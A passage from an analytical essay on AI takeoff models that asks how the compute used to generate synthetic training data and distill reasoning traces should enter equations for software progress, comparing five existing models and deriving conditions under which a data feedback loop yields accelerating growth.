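The second result is about scale. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, written for Epoch AI, start from the fact that a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. They assume that twice the inference compute gives twice the output, and that 1 OOM of training compute always replaces c OOM of inference. Together these assumptions force output to be proportional to

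$$I\,T^{c}$$

They take c to be around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling all the chips then doubles both I and T and gives four times the output, with a factor of two from more copies and a factor of two from better ones. This only requires the exchange to work within some range of ratios between T and I, since a developer that doubles both stays at the same ratio. Returns must still stop increasing eventually, because every product needs some minimum of compute, and extra training cannot reduce the compute needed below that.

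Epoch AI illustrates the consequence with an economy in which AI systems manufacture chips. A fixed fraction of the chips goes to training, the rest to making more chips, and nothing wears out. If c is 1, the growth rate doubles each time the chip stock and the accumulated training compute double. This acceleration depends on a rising stock of chips. With the number of chips fixed, the formula gives a best split between training and inference (half and half when c is 1) and no further gain beyond that. The acceleration is not self-sustaining in the sense that takeoff models use, and generated data plays no part in it.

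### A recurring cost and a one-time cost

An exchange rate describes different ways to reach the same capability. It has no time variable, so it cannot serve as a law of motion. A developer that runs its model with 30 times more compute gets better answers, but the model itself stays the same, and each new query needs the extra compute again. Whether that compute affects later models depends on how the answers are used. Ord (2025) similarly argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of more inference depend on whether it goes into deployment or into a training programme inside the company.

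Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users but pays for inference on every use. For a fixed level of capability, this recurring cost falls very roughly 5–10-fold a year, partly because of distillation. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, a newer one needed 5 million. Since the newer model charged more per token, the cost fell about threefold in those eight months.

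Distillation turns the recurring cost into a one-time cost. Let a normal query take Q operations, and suppose that the developer gets the better answers by running the model with m times as much compute, which here counts as amplification. Distillation costs F operations in total, including both generation and training. Afterwards the model needs only r times the normal compute to give answers as good as the amplified ones. The developer breaks even after

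$$n = \frac{F}{(m-r)\,Q}$$

queries. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 5,000 tokens per answer, so that Q is 10^15. Let m be 30 and F be 10^24. If the model keeps the whole gain, r is 1 and each query saves 29 × 10^15 operations. Distillation then pays for itself after about 34 million queries.

The assumed budget is generous. If the filter accepts a quarter of the amplified traces and the developer trains once on versions cut to 5,000 tokens, 10^24 operations are enough for about 8 million accepted traces, nearly seven times as many as OpenThoughts3 contains.

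The break-even point moves with the share of the gain that survives:

| Compute the distilled model still needs, relative to a normal query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|
| 1× | 34 million |
| 10× | 50 million |
| 25× | 200 million |

Even the number of queries in the last row is small for a popular product. Villalobos and Atkinson use an example with 300 million queries a day, which would reach the number in the first row in less than three hours. A model that only a company's own research agents use, at perhaps a million queries a day, would take about five weeks to reach the same number. The developer may then prefer to keep spending extra inference compute on each query, particularly if a better model is due within a couple of months.

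It is harder to tell whether the model keeps the gain than the arithmetic suggests. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle overall and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, where developers usually measure the gain. There is probably also a size below which no amount of distillation produces a capable general agent.

For takeoff models, the important part of the example is the distilled model, which gives the better answers with the original amount of inference compute and can be the starting point for the next round. The exchange rate only indicates how far ahead of the student the amplified teacher is. On ordinary language tasks, 30 times more inference is worth something like 1 OOM of training compute. Suppose the original model took 10^25 operations to train. Training a model with ten times as much compute would take another 9 × 10^25 operations. Distillation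 would bring the same improvement for about a ninetieth of that if the student kept all of the teacher's gain. A law of motion for generated data needs to include how much of the gain the student keeps and how much the distilled model would gain from a further 30-fold amplification, but none of the exchange-rate studies measured either quantity.

### From an exchange rate to an exponent

The exchange rate does appear in one recent takeoff model, where it measures the value of better AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues write effective AI labour as

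$$C^{\gamma} K$$

K is research inference compute, which stands in for the number of AI researchers. The exponent γ gives the value of a more capable researcher relative to more researchers of the same kind. The γ derived from Villalobos and Atkinson's results is about 0.15–0.3.

One order of magnitude of training compute is worth 1–2 orders of magnitude of inference compute, so 1% more training compute is worth 1–2% more inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability, C, as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 1% more training compute raises C by about 6.5%. Dividing 1 and 2 by 6.5 gives the range for γ, 0.15 to 0.31. The exchange rates of 1.16 and 1.4 from the GPQA check would put γ at 0.18 and 0.22 respectively.

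The exponent looks small because of the index's scale. A tenfold rise in training compute adds about 15 points to the index, and each point is equivalent to having between 16% and 35% more AI researchers. But better AI researchers raise total research effort only in proportion to their share of the research budget. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, acceleration becomes self-sustaining when one more point raises research effort by 15%. To reach that threshold, research inference would have to make up between half and all of research spending, and they think its share is probably still low.

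They also warn that the estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies with different tasks and generations of models. Another weakness is that the formula, like the one in *Train once, deploy many*, lets quantity replace quality at the same rate without limit, whereas the measured exchange usually ends after one or two orders of magnitude. It implies that enough weak researchers would equal any strong one, which is implausible for problems that the weak ones never solve.

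γ does not carry over to generation compute with G in place of K, because γ measures the value of better researchers, while G produces data, which is a separate input to capability in Cunningham and colleagues' model. The exchange rate compares ways of doing the same task equally well, which fits weaker and stronger researchers working on one problem. For data generation, it could at most indicate how many accepted traces a given amount of compute yields on a fixed set of problems. That number can rise steeply while the data stock hardly grows, because the problems become too easy for the next model to learn much from them.

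## Where existing takeoff models count this compute

A takeoff model needs a variable for data to distinguish between producing more traces and producing better training data. Of the five models compared here, which date from 2023 to September 2026, only the newest has one. In that model, data grows because developers have more money to spend on it. None of the five has an equation in which generation compute (G) adds to the data stock (D).

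All five takeoff models still include the chips that generate traces, since they include a developer's compute in some form. But generating traces both uses chip-hours and improves the developer's next AI model, and these two effects can end up in different variables. For example, the chip-hours might count as research compute while the improvement counts as software progress. The takeoff model then has no link between them, so it projects the same improvement however many chip-hours go to traces, even if none do.

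The models use different letters for the same quantities, so the equations below use the letters defined earlier, plus L for research labour. Most models measure capability (C) by effective compute (AT), which is training compute multiplied by software. If software doubles, the same amount of training compute counts as twice as much.

### Compute as an input to research

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model simulates the whole economy. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three CES functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and total factor productivity (how much output a given set of inputs yields). Labour and productivity follow paths fixed in advance. The outputs of the three functions determine the capital, compute and automation in the next time step.

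In outline, software improves in two steps:

$$R = F(\text{capital},\ L,\ \text{effective compute},\ \text{automation}), \qquad \dot{A} = R^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

F is the CES function for software research and gives the research effort, R, for the Jones law.

In Davidson's model, AI systems can do more tasks, both in research and in the rest of the economy, as the effective compute of the largest training run grows. Davidson's median estimate was that it would take 3.6 years to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and the median date for full automation was 2045. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), newer figures for compute and algorithms bring that date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

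A modeler could count the compute used to generate traces in either of two places, one of which is the largest training run. If it is counted there, an operation used to write traces raises automation as much as one used to update weights, whether the traces solve new problems or ones the model already solves easily.

If compute used to generate traces counts as research, it is added to the compute for experiments and AI researchers, and its contribution is subject to the diminishing returns of research. Suppose λ is 0.5 and 1% more compute adds 0.4% to research effort. Doubling the compute in software research then raises the yearly gain in software by only about 15%. Returns to research are low because discoveries take labour as well as compute and because parallel projects overlap. Sampling more solutions from an existing model also has diminishing returns, but for other reasons, so there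 is no particular reason to expect the same exponents.

In Davidson's model, a parameter for trading inference compute against training compute would change which tasks AI could do after a training run of a given size. The software equation would stay the same, and the extra inference compute would not contribute to the next training run. Epoch AI's model of the economy has such a parameter.

### Training compute and inference compute

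*GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates how investment in AI changes the economy. An imaginary planner divides spending between chips, research and other capital, and divides effective compute between training and inference, so as to get the most valuable stream of consumption over time. If U is the effective compute that has gone into the largest training run, the relevant equations are

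$$\dot{U} = \text{effective compute allocated to training}$$

$$C = U\,\iota^{1/m}$$

$$\dot{A} = \theta\, I^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

In the second equation, ι is the factor by which a task can exceed the normal amount of inference compute, and m is the number of OOM of inference that replace one OOM of training. With m at 2, a hundredfold increase in inference makes a run of 10^30 operations as capable as one of 10^31. The range for m, 1 to 2, comes from Villalobos and Atkinson, and ι has a maximum because the exchange they measured has a limited span. In the third equation, I is the money spent on software research and θ is a constant. (The paper writes the compute allocated to training as D(t), which has nothing to do with data.)

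In a footnote, *GATE* lists synthetic data generation as a phase of modern training, alongside pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It therefore counts generation compute as part of the allocation to training, and an operation spent generating traces adds as much to U as any other training operation.

GATE could greatly understate the effect of this compute. In the earlier distillation example, using 10^24 operations to generate traces from a model trained with 10^25 could at best match a tenfold larger training run. In GATE's equations, those operations raise U by only 10%. The remaining factor of about nine would have to count as software progress, but traces cannot cause that in GATE, where software depends only on research spending and the level already reached.

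Inference compute does not appear in the equation for U. It can affect later training only through the economy. More inference lets AI systems do more work, which raises output, and the planner invests part of the extra output in chips and research. The takeoff model has no step in which the AI systems' answers become training data.

The AI Futures Project says that GATE, like Davidson's model, splits AI research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. But GATE's software equation has no capability term, so better AI speeds up software research only by increasing the budget for it.

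*GATE* lists the availability and quality of data among its omissions, and Epoch AI's documentation recommends the model for studying the case where capability improves only through more physical compute and better algorithms. A is therefore supposed to measure algorithms alone. But as evidence for A, *GATE* cites studies in which the compute needed for a given score halves every 9 to 16 months, and better data would contribute to that fall too.

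### Data as part of software

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) begins at the point where AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, and holds the compute for AI research constant from then on. For concreteness, it has 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, take the place of every researcher. Three equations describe what follows:

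$$\dot{A} = aR^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}, \qquad R = (bL)^{\alpha}(cE)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad L = dA$$

Research effort combines cognitive labour with experiment compute, and α is its elasticity with respect to labour. Labour rises in proportion to software, since better software allows the same chips to do more research. The letters a to d are constants. Because E is fixed as well, substituting the second and third equations into the first makes $\dot{A}$ proportional to

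$$A^{1-\beta+\lambda\alpha}$$

Growth accelerates if λα is larger than β. Forethought uses r for the ratio λα/β and estimates that it is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If λα is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is 1.2 and each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. To stop growth from continuing forever, the model lowers r by a fixed amount with every doubling, so that r reaches zero at a ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting level. The simulations give a probability of about 60% that AI will make more than three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in under a year.

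Software here means every source of AI progress except more compute, including data, fine-tuning and techniques that use extra inference on each question. Unlike the A defined at the start, this A includes better data. Forethought acknowledges that the model does not distinguish between AI systems that improve software by generating synthetic data and those that improve it by designing new algorithms.

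The equations therefore count the benefit of generated traces as software progress but omit the compute used to generate them. If a developer moves a fifth of its experiment compute to generating traces and α is 0.5, research effort falls by about 11%. Nothing in the equations rises to offset this, so they imply that no developer would generate traces.

The constants make up for part of this. Forethought sets them to match growth rates at the start of the simulation, when developers would already be generating traces, so they include the benefit of spending the usual share of compute on traces. The model leaves out any change in that share, such as one a developer might make when human text runs short.

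The model creates a further difficulty by dividing past progress into compute and software. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to each. Growth in generation compute belongs to the compute half, and better methods for generating and filtering traces belong to the software half. Once total compute stops growing, as it does in the simulation, generation compute can grow only by taking compute from other uses. Each operation might still yield better data, without any research effort, as the generating model becomes more capable. Forethought's equations could represent this gain only as a higher exponent on A, which would look the same as discoveries becoming easier to make.

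### Data in step with algorithms

The AI Futures Project published its current model in December 2025. It forecasts when AI will fully automate coding, when AI will match the best human researchers, and how fast progress will be after that. A developer's compute goes in fixed percentages to training, experiments and automated coders, and software follows

$$\dot{A} = \tau X A^{1-\beta}$$

Here τ is research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions and at choosing and interpreting experiments. X is experiment throughput, which depends on experiment compute and coding labour, $L_c$:

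$$X = \left(w\,(E^{0.65})^{\rho} + (1-w)\,(L_c^{0.5})^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The default exponents, 0.65 and 0.5, both give diminishing returns. With ρ at about −0.16, extra coders only partly make up for a shortage of experiment compute. Coding labour is a CES combination of many coding tasks, and automation compute adds to the work of human coders on each task that AI can do. The tasks substitute poorly for one another, so those that AI cannot yet do limit how much automating the others helps.

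Effective compute raises both the share of coding tasks that AI can do and the research taste of AI systems. Taste matters more once AI has taken over research. If it improves fast enough relative to how fast ideas get harder to find, progress accelerates even without more compute or better coding. In the AI Futures Project's median case, taste improves too slowly for this, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

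None of the three uses of compute quite fits generating traces. Counting it as training compute seems most natural, but the choice of category makes a large difference. Doubling training compute immediately doubles effective compute. Doubling experiment compute raises throughput by about 25%, if compute and coding contribute equally at the start. That increase only makes software improve faster from then on.

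The AI Futures Project says the model implicitly assumes that any progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Under that assumption, two developers whose algorithms improve equally fast also get equally good data, even if one uses a fifth of its chips to generate traces and the other uses none. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, thinks including data would lengthen timelines a little, at least where developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data. He moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly for this reason and partly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model.

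Lifland adjusts for data as a bottleneck. A feedback loop from capability to data could have the opposite effect, and the proportionality assumption leaves out that possibility too.

A fifth is not an extreme share of compute to use for traces. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, AI 2027, projected that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company would use 20% of its compute to generate synthetic data. It would use 35% for experiments and 5–10% to run AI researchers, so generating data would take two to four times as much compute as research inference. For a company with the equivalent of 15 to 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, 20% is 3 to 4 million, close to the 4 million that Dean estimates were available worldwide at the end of 2023.

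The projection depends on the very fast progress of the AI 2027 scenario, and it has no equation for what the traces contribute. The later model does have equations for progress, but its compute budget has no separate entry for traces. Combining the two would require an estimate of how much each additional unit of generation compute improves a model, which neither includes.

A simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model has even fewer places to put this compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes research progress a product of powers of labour and compute, so that each has a constant elasticity, and uses a Jones law for software. The share of research tasks that AI can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve as software improves, but never quite reaches 100%. When AI does its tasks much faster than humans do theirs, labour speeds up by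 a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

which is 10 when AI does 90% of the tasks and 100 when it does 99%. A modeler who wanted to add generation compute to the research equation would have to include it in the compute term, along with experiments. It would then help only by speeding up research, as in Davidson's model when generation counts as a research input.

### Data as an input of its own

Cunningham and colleagues represent their model as a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow runs from an input to something it helps to produce. An elasticity gives the strength of each arrow. A stock, such as the level of software, has a separate node from its yearly addition. To test for acceleration, they again multiply elasticities and add up the products, this time along every path from the stock back to its own yearly addition. Leaving out an arrow is the same as setting its elasticity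 to zero, so the graph shows which loops the model rules out.

The version with bottlenecks has two main relationships:

$$\dot{A} = f(A, C, L, E, K), \qquad C = g(A, T, D)$$

In this version, research inference compute goes into research, and data (D) goes into capability. No arrow leads into D, so the amount of data is fixed. A shortage of data can limit capability, but data cannot create a feedback loop, so the condition for acceleration is the same as without D. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Ho and colleagues, who argue that most progress in algorithms lets developers get more out of the same data, in which case a shortage may never arise.

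A further version adds economic output, Y, which can be either a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. Output pays for more compute of every kind and for more data, and this gives data an incoming arrow:

$$C \rightarrow Y \rightarrow \dot{D} \rightarrow D \rightarrow C$$

More capable models bring in more money, the money buys more data, and the data makes the next model more capable.

With several stocks growing at once, adding up the paths for software alone is no longer enough. The general test, from work by Davidson and colleagues in 2026, uses a matrix of elasticities that records how strongly each stock speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the stocks reinforce one another overall, exceeds one. For this model, the test reduces to a sum of three terms:

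$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\phi} + \varepsilon_{Y,C}\left(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}\right) + \frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}}{1-\phi}\left(\varepsilon_{\dot{A},E}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},K}\right) > 1$$

Each ε is the elasticity of its first subscript with respect to its second, and φ is the exponent from the Jones law. The first term is the core feedback loop. The second covers spending on training compute and data, which raise capability directly. The third covers spending on experiment compute and research inference compute, which raise capability by improving software.

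The formula assumes that 1% more output adds 1% to the yearly growth in each kind of compute and in data. It also assumes that neither φ nor the second term is above one, because either term above one would produce acceleration by itself.

Some invented values show how data can matter. Let φ be 0.5. Suppose 1% more software gives 1% more capability, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.3% and raises revenue by 0.2%. Suppose also that 1% more training compute raises capability by 1%, 1% more data raises it by 0.5%, and raising both E and K by 1% speeds up research by 0.4%.

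| Loop | Contribution | Contribution if revenue does not respond to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Core feedback loop | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Money for training compute | 0.20 | 0 |
| Money for data | 0.10 | 0 |
| Money for experiment and research inference compute | 0.16 | 0 |
| Total | 1.06 | 0.60 |

Growth accelerates with these numbers, but without the data loop the total would be 0.96 and growth would fade. The acceleration depends on a growing budget, so it is not self-sustaining in the sense used here. If the budget does not grow, data contributes nothing, however good the model is at generating it.

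For generated traces, the main gap in this graph is that a more capable model can raise the data stock only by earning money. The equations have no term for a model that directly produces better data with the same chips, and the graph has no arrow from research inference compute to data.

Compute used to generate traces could still be counted in one of three ways. Counting it as training compute would make it raise capability by the same amount whatever the quality of the traces. Counting it as research inference compute would make it help discover better algorithms, which traces don't do. The best fit is probably to count it as part of the money spent on data, which would treat examples from a developer's own chips the same way as examples from a contractor. The amount of data per dollar would then stay the same as AI models improved, so the takeoff model would leave out any feedback loop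 from better generators.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss the possibility in words. They suggest that developers may find it easier to expand the supply of data for the later stages of training and to automate its production, and that AI systems could help design future reinforcement learning environments. As future work, they list separate research sectors for software, hardware and data, and a distinction between better data and more data.

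Their appendix already adds a second sector for inference. It splits software into training efficiency and inference efficiency, which is the useful work done per operation of K. Multiplying K by inference efficiency gives effective inference compute, which speeds up research on both kinds of software. This creates a new loop in which a more capable model helps researchers find better inference software, the same compute can then run more AI researchers, and their additional research improves training.

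This loop's strength adds to the core loop's, so it could push growth over the threshold when the core loop alone is too weak. Its strength is the product of the elasticities around the loop, divided by each kind of software's shortfall, which is how far that software is from accelerating through its own direct feedback. If the product is 0.06 and both shortfalls are 0.5, the loop contributes 0.06 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.24. This is four times the product because each gain also makes later gains easier within its own sector, so a weak link between two sectors can matter more than its elasticities suggest.

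The version in the appendix gives inference its own feedback loop but leaves out data and experiment compute to keep the diagram simple. The versions that include data have no separate inference sector.

The evidence on the inference loop so far is discouraging. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and measured how the gains grew with spending. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains roughly levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept making progress at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents' curve comes from a single run. It also measures returns to K on one narrow research problem, so it doesn't show whether more generation compute would improve a model's training data.

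### The five models compared

The table shows separately whether each model has a variable for data and whether better AI can increase that variable. If a model has no explicit place for generation compute, the second column gives the closest fit.

| Model | Counts generation compute as | Has a variable for data? | Can capability raise data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Part of the largest training run, or compute for software research | No | No |
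| *GATE* | Training compute, with the same value per operation as any other | No | No |
| Forethought | No separate cost; the benefit counts as software | No, data is part of software | Only as part of software progress, through research |
| AI Futures Project | Training compute, as the closest of three fixed shares | No, data improves in proportion to algorithms | Only by speeding up research on algorithms |
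| Cunningham and colleagues | Spending on data | Yes | Only by raising economic output, which pays for data |

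## Three ways to write the term, and which one adds a feedback loop

A modeler can put generation compute (G) into research effort, into the training compute of the next model, or into the data stock (D). Only the last option can add a new feedback loop to a takeoff model, and only if better AI produces more useful data with the same chips. The derivations here use the elasticity method of Cunningham and colleagues, who do not write down any of the three versions.

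The numerical exponents are invented unless a source is named. The equations omit constant multipliers, which change how fast growth happens but not whether it accelerates.

### Generation compute as a research input

The smallest change to an existing model adds G to the inputs of research:

$$R = L^{\alpha}E^{\beta}G^{\gamma}, \qquad \dot{A} = R^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

R is research effort, L is research labour and E is experiment compute. Research inference compute (K) would enter in the same way as E. The exponents α, β and γ are the elasticities of effort with respect to each input. Other models use these letters for different things. As before, λ gives the returns to effort, and φ gives the effect of the existing level of software (A) on further progress.

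This version suits a takeoff model like Forethought's, which counts data as part of software, because traces then contribute to A. If A excludes data, the equation wrongly implies that traces produce new algorithms.

Suppose the developer has a compute budget X for research and gives a share s of it to traces and the rest to experiments. Substituting G = sX and E = (1 − s)X gives

$$R = s^{\gamma}(1-s)^{\beta}\,L^{\alpha}X^{\beta+\gamma}$$

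If s is constant, the first two factors are constant too, and only labour and total research compute can vary. A modeler who fitted one exponent to total research compute, without modelling reasoning traces separately, would get β + γ and make the same forecast. With β at 0.4 and γ at 0.1, doubling the compute budget raises effort by 41% in either model. Modelling the traces separately also does not strengthen the core feedback loop, because better software does not raise E or G while the budget stays fixed.

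Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a model of how small improvements spread from one AI system to its successors. He defines a reproduction number, which is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above one, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. In his basic model, adding compute, money or researchers raises both quantities by the same proportion, so the number stays the same. Progress can therefore be very fast without being self-amplifying, or self-amplifying but still slow.

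Adding G separately is more useful when the shares are changing. Cunningham and colleagues note that a developer minimising its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity. Here the best share for traces is γ/(β + γ), or 20%. Raising the share from 10% to 20% increases research effort by only about 2%, and raising it further to 40% reduces effort by more than 4%. But raising the share from 1% to 10% gives 21% more effort from the same chips.

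If that move happened in a year when the research budget tripled, compute would multiply effort by 2.1 instead of 1.7. A forecaster who tracked only the budget might attribute the difference to better researchers and project it forward, but the extra growth would end once the share stopped changing. Shares can change this quickly. OpenAI's share for coding inference rose 100-fold, for example, though that was research inference.

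The product form also assumes that more experiments can always make up for a shortage of traces, but that there is no progress without any traces. If the inputs substitute well, a CES function keeps the first assumption but allows progress without traces. If they substitute poorly, it still requires some traces, but more experiments can't always make up for a shortage, because the scarcer input limits how much the other can add. For example, in an equally weighted CES function with ρ = −1 and E and G starting equal, multiplying experiment compute alone by ten raises the combined input by 82%, and no increase in experiment compute can more than double it. In the product form with both exponents at 0.5, the same tenfold increase raises the combined input by 216%.

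However, if E and G both rise tenfold, the combined input rises tenfold for any value of ρ, so with fixed shares G still behaves like part of total compute. Poor substitution matters when something other than chip supply limits trace generation, such as too few problems with checkable answers, but this creates a bottleneck rather than a feedback loop.

Poor substitution between labour and compute would also weaken the core feedback loop, because each additional AI researcher would achieve less on a fixed compute budget. Cunningham and colleagues describe existing estimates of how well the two substitute as inconclusive.

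### A multiplier on training compute

Good traces can also make each operation of training achieve more. In that case, effective training compute, normally AT, becomes

$$A\,T\,m(G/T)$$

The multiplier m equals one when the developer generates no traces, and it rises with diminishing returns as the ratio of generation compute to training compute increases. It depends on this ratio rather than on G alone because a training run ten times larger needs roughly ten times as many traces to keep the same mix of data.

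This version can represent the gain of up to tenfold that *GATE* misses in the earlier distillation example. A multiplier m of about 10 at G/T = 0.1 would capture all of it. Nobody has measured m over a useful range of ratios, so the table uses an invented formula, m = 1 + 2√(G/T). The last column assumes a fixed total budget for generation and training.

| G ÷ T | Multiplier | Effective training compute, compared with spending the whole budget on training |
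|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 1.48 |
| 0.38 | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 7.32 | 0.67 |

A developer with this multiplier does best at a ratio of about 0.38, where it gains 62%. The gain comes only once, because if the developer keeps that ratio as its budget grows, effective training compute rises in proportion to the budget, as it would without traces.

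A one-time gain can still change the dates in a forecast. Suppose capability (C) is proportional to effective training compute, and 1% more capability speeds up software research by 0.3%. The 62% gain then immediately makes research about 16% faster. If the core feedback loop were already strong enough to sustain acceleration, milestones would come sooner. If growth were fading, it would still fade, because the elasticities are unchanged, but from a higher starting point.

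A rising ratio of generation compute to training compute temporarily speeds up growth. Suppose training compute triples in a year while generation compute grows tenfold, starting from a ratio of 0.1. The ratio reaches 0.33, the multiplier rises from 1.63 to 2.15, and effective training compute grows about fourfold before any software progress, compared with threefold at a constant ratio. To an outside observer, that year could look like the start of an acceleration. But at these rates the ratio passes 0.38 within 14 months, after which the developer would do better to put more of its next chips into training.

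The multiplier m contains a feedback loop only if it depends on something besides the ratio. For example, if traces written by a more capable model raise m at the same ratio, capability feeds back into the training of the next model. This effect is easier to follow in a version of the term that has a separate variable for data.

### A data stock that grows faster with better models

The third version has three equations:

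$$\dot{D} = G^{\eta}C^{\theta}D^{-\mu}, \qquad C = A^{a}D^{d}, \qquad \dot{A} = A^{\phi}C^{\kappa}$$

In words, generation compute and a capable model add to the data stock. Data and software determine how capable the next model is, and a capable model speeds up software research. A excludes improvements in data. Labour and every use of compute are held fixed, so most of them are included in the constants, but G is written separately to show its effect.

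| Exponent | What rises by 1% | What changes by the percentage given |
|---|---|---|
| η | Generation compute | Yearly addition to data |
| θ | Capability of the generating model | Yearly addition to data |
| μ | Data stock | Yearly addition to data, which falls |
| a | Software | Capability of the next model |
| d | Data stock | Capability of the next model |
| φ | Software | Yearly addition to software |
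| κ | Capability | Yearly addition to software |

A more capable model may produce more accepted traces per chip-hour, or traces from which the next model learns more. The exponent θ covers both effects. The exponent μ is included because a large stock of traces already contains much of what a new one could add. Because training compute is fixed, the next model cannot be trained on more text, so most growth in D has to come from quality.

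To find out whether growth accelerates, suppose capability grows at a steady rate $g_C$, and ask what growth in software and data that can support. Software grows steadily at a rate $g_A$ only if its yearly addition grows at the same rate as its level:

$$\phi g_A + \kappa g_C = g_A \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_A = \frac{\kappa}{1-\phi}\,g_C$$

The same reasoning for data, with generation compute fixed, gives

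$$\theta g_C - \mu g_D = g_D \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_D = \frac{\theta}{1+\mu}\,g_C$$

Together, this growth in software and data raises capability at the rate $a g_A + d g_D$. If that is faster than the growth in capability that supported it, growth speeds up. Dividing by $g_C$ gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

$$\frac{\kappa a}{1-\phi} + \frac{\theta d}{1+\mu} > 1$$

The matrix test used by Cunningham and colleagues gives the same answer. With software first and data second, the elasticities of the two yearly additions with respect to the two stocks are

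$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \phi+\kappa a & \kappa d \\ \theta a & \theta d-\mu \end{pmatrix}$$

When neither diagonal entry exceeds one, growth accelerates if the determinant of I − M is negative, where I is the identity matrix. That requires

$$(1-\phi-\kappa a)(1+\mu-\theta d) < \kappa d\,\theta a$$

Expanding the left side produces a κaθd term that cancels the right side, and dividing the rest by (1 − φ)(1 + μ) gives the sum. The condition assumes φ < 1 and θd < 1 + μ. If φ > 1, software accelerates without help from AI, and if θd > 1 + μ, data and capability accelerate each other without software research.

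The term κa/(1 − φ) represents the core feedback loop. The term θd/(1 + μ) adds a new loop, in which greater capability produces more data and more data raises capability, without the discovery of a better training method. If θ is zero, this loop disappears. The developer still adds data every year, and the data still improves models, but the additions do not grow with capability. If μ is also zero, the stock of data grows by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls.

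*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a model's ability to generate its own training data does not establish that the model will improve. An independent check, such as a proof checker, can supply a real signal. But θ is above zero only if a better model gets more useful traces through that check per chip-hour.

The condition for growth to accelerate does not include η, the elasticity with respect to generation compute. If η is 0.5, doubling generation compute raises the yearly addition to data by 41%, but the θ and d needed for acceleration stay the same. Heavy spending on traces is therefore not evidence of a feedback loop, because it could equally mean that developers find traces useful and need a lot of chips to make them.

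η would matter if better models earned money that paid for more generation chips, but that growth would depend on a growing budget. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, study a different data loop, in which economic activity produces data that makes automated tasks more productive and lets firms automate further ones. Their model produces explosive growth when capital accumulates too. The loop from θ would work even if a developer's revenue and stock of chips never changed.

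### Why two weak loops can add up

Neither loop has to reach one by itself. Burtsev finds the same for companies that learn from one another. If two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains from the other with a strength of 0.4, the number for the pair is 1.1. Their improvements then amplify, even though neither developer could sustain this alone. Treating software and data as the two participants in his equations gives exactly the sum in the condition above.

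His result also means that the answer can depend on whether a modeler represents one company or the whole industry. Developers often train on other developers' traces, as with the QwQ-32B traces in OpenThoughts3. Someone modeling one company would treat such data as an outside input, while someone modeling the whole industry would have to consider whether the students' traces later improve the teachers.

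*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines research sectors with economic feedback in a more general model. In one simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation of research in other sectors lead to growth without limit within six years. Feedback loops that would be too weak separately can therefore change a forecast when combined. The paper's abstract does not describe data generation as one of the sectors.

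The terms add up only if both loops run through the same capability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broader ones that matter for the economy. A similar distinction matters for traces. Checkable traces may make a model much better at competition mathematics, and the model may then write much better mathematics traces, without becoming any more useful to AI researchers. In that case, each loop's term would have to exceed one on its own.

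Partial overlap may not be enough either. Suppose the core loop is 0.59 and the data loop is 0.45, for a total of 1.04. By the same determinant, growth accelerates only if extra data improves research ability at least 85% as much as it improves the ability to write good traces. A modeler who estimates θ and d from mathematics benchmarks and adds the result to the core loop could therefore wrongly predict that growth accelerates.

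Better software for running models adds a further route. Besides letting the same chips do more research, as in the appendix by Cunningham and colleagues, it could let them write more traces. Suppose 1% more software raises the yearly addition to data by ν per cent, whatever the generating model's capability. The left side of the condition then gains a third term:

$$\frac{\kappa\,d\,\nu}{(1-\phi)(1+\mu)}$$

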